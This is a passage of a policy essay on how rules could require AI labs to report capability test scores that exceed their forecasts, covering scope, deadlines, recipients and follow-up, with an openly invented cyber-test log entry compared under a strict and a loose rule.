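A drafter must first decide which capabilities the rule covers. "Dangerous capabilities" is too vague. When the US road safety regulator left it unclear which documents about defects carmakers had to hand over, carmakers denied that the problems were safety-related. One of them later recalled vehicles for the problems the regulator had identified. A better rule would list skills, such as hacking and help with biological weapons, and name a test for each. It would also cover serious skills for which no forecast exists, but not harmless ones such as chess. *California SB 53* (2025) states that reporting would help the government respond if threatening "advanced capabilities emerge", but none of the law's four kinds of incident is a test result.

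The size of a miss can determine who receives the report. A lab could log every score outside its forecast range, and notify an outside body only when the score also exceeds what its safeguards were designed for. The log should include scores below the range, because nobody can measure bias in the forecasts without them. The lab rarely needs to report these low scores externally, unless it relied on one that turned out to be wrong.

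Wei and Heim suggest phased deadlines for severe incidents, with a short first notice followed by details once the company has investigated. The rule also has to specify when the deadline starts. The FAA's 10 days run from the violation, or from when the pilot "became aware or should have been aware" of it. Under similar wording, a lab couldn't delay its report by taking months to decide what a score meant.

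Choosing who reads the reports means balancing trust against power. According to NASA, the FAA chose it as an independent third party between the regulator and the industry because the public trusts it. But NASA's reporting system has no authority to correct hazards and can only warn others about them. A regulator can demand changes, and the threat of this may improve behaviour. One study found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model will transfer easily to AI, where competition discourages sharing and there are almost no unions to help run the programmes.

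Labs should have few separate places to send their reports, regardless of who reads them. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap.

Finally, the rule should require that after a report, the lab rerun the test under the forecast's conditions, review any safeguard that relied on the lower predicted score, and issue a corrected forecast without deleting the original.

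### An invented log entry under two rules

The following log entry is invented. It concerns a model that exceeded its forecast range only when testers gave it more computing time.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Forecast, March 2 | 90% range of 30% to 50% on version 3 of the cyber test, using up to 1 million tokens per problem |
| Result, March 9 | 46% with 1 million tokens |
| Result, March 20 | 72% with 10 million tokens, a budget for which the lab had made no forecast |
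| Safeguards | Adequate for scores up to 60% |
| Exposure | Staff have used the model since March 10 with no token limit |
| Checks | No sign of contamination or grading errors; a repeat run scored 70% |
| Harm | None found |

The two rules below, also invented, make different choices about what to do with it.

| Choice | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Listed dangerous skills, plus serious skills with no forecast | Skills for which the lab's own policy has a threshold |
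| Size of miss | Any score above the range, with any budget a user could afford | A score above the range under the forecast's exact conditions that also reaches a capability threshold |
| Shortfalls | The lab logs and checks them | The lab ignores them |
| Who files | Software, or any employee | The project's manager |
| Deadline | First notice in 3 days, full report in 30 | The next quarterly review |
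| Reader | The lab's safety team and an outside body | The lab's safety team |
| What must follow | Retest, safeguard review and corrected forecast | Whatever the manager decides |

Under the strict rule, the 72% score triggers an entry on March 20. The lab notifies the outside body by March 23 and sends it the full report by April 19. The safeguard review would quickly find that staff had been able to use the larger budget for ten days under protections meant for a weaker model. The lab would probably limit staff token budgets and record a precursor that began on March 10.

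Under the loose rule, the lab has nothing to report. Its forecast was correct, because the model scored 46% under the conditions the forecast specified. Staff could keep using the model with unlimited tokens, and the lab would still be following the rule.

The strict rule is flawed too, because it can require reports of unsurprising results. Scores usually rise with the budget, so a lab that tries enough budgets will often find one that takes the model above 50%. If a tenfold increase normally adds 10 points, a score of 56% with 10 million tokens would be no surprise, but the lab would still have to report it. The lab could fix this by making a separate forecast for each budget. With a range of 40% to 62% for 10 million tokens, only the 72% would count as an exceedance.
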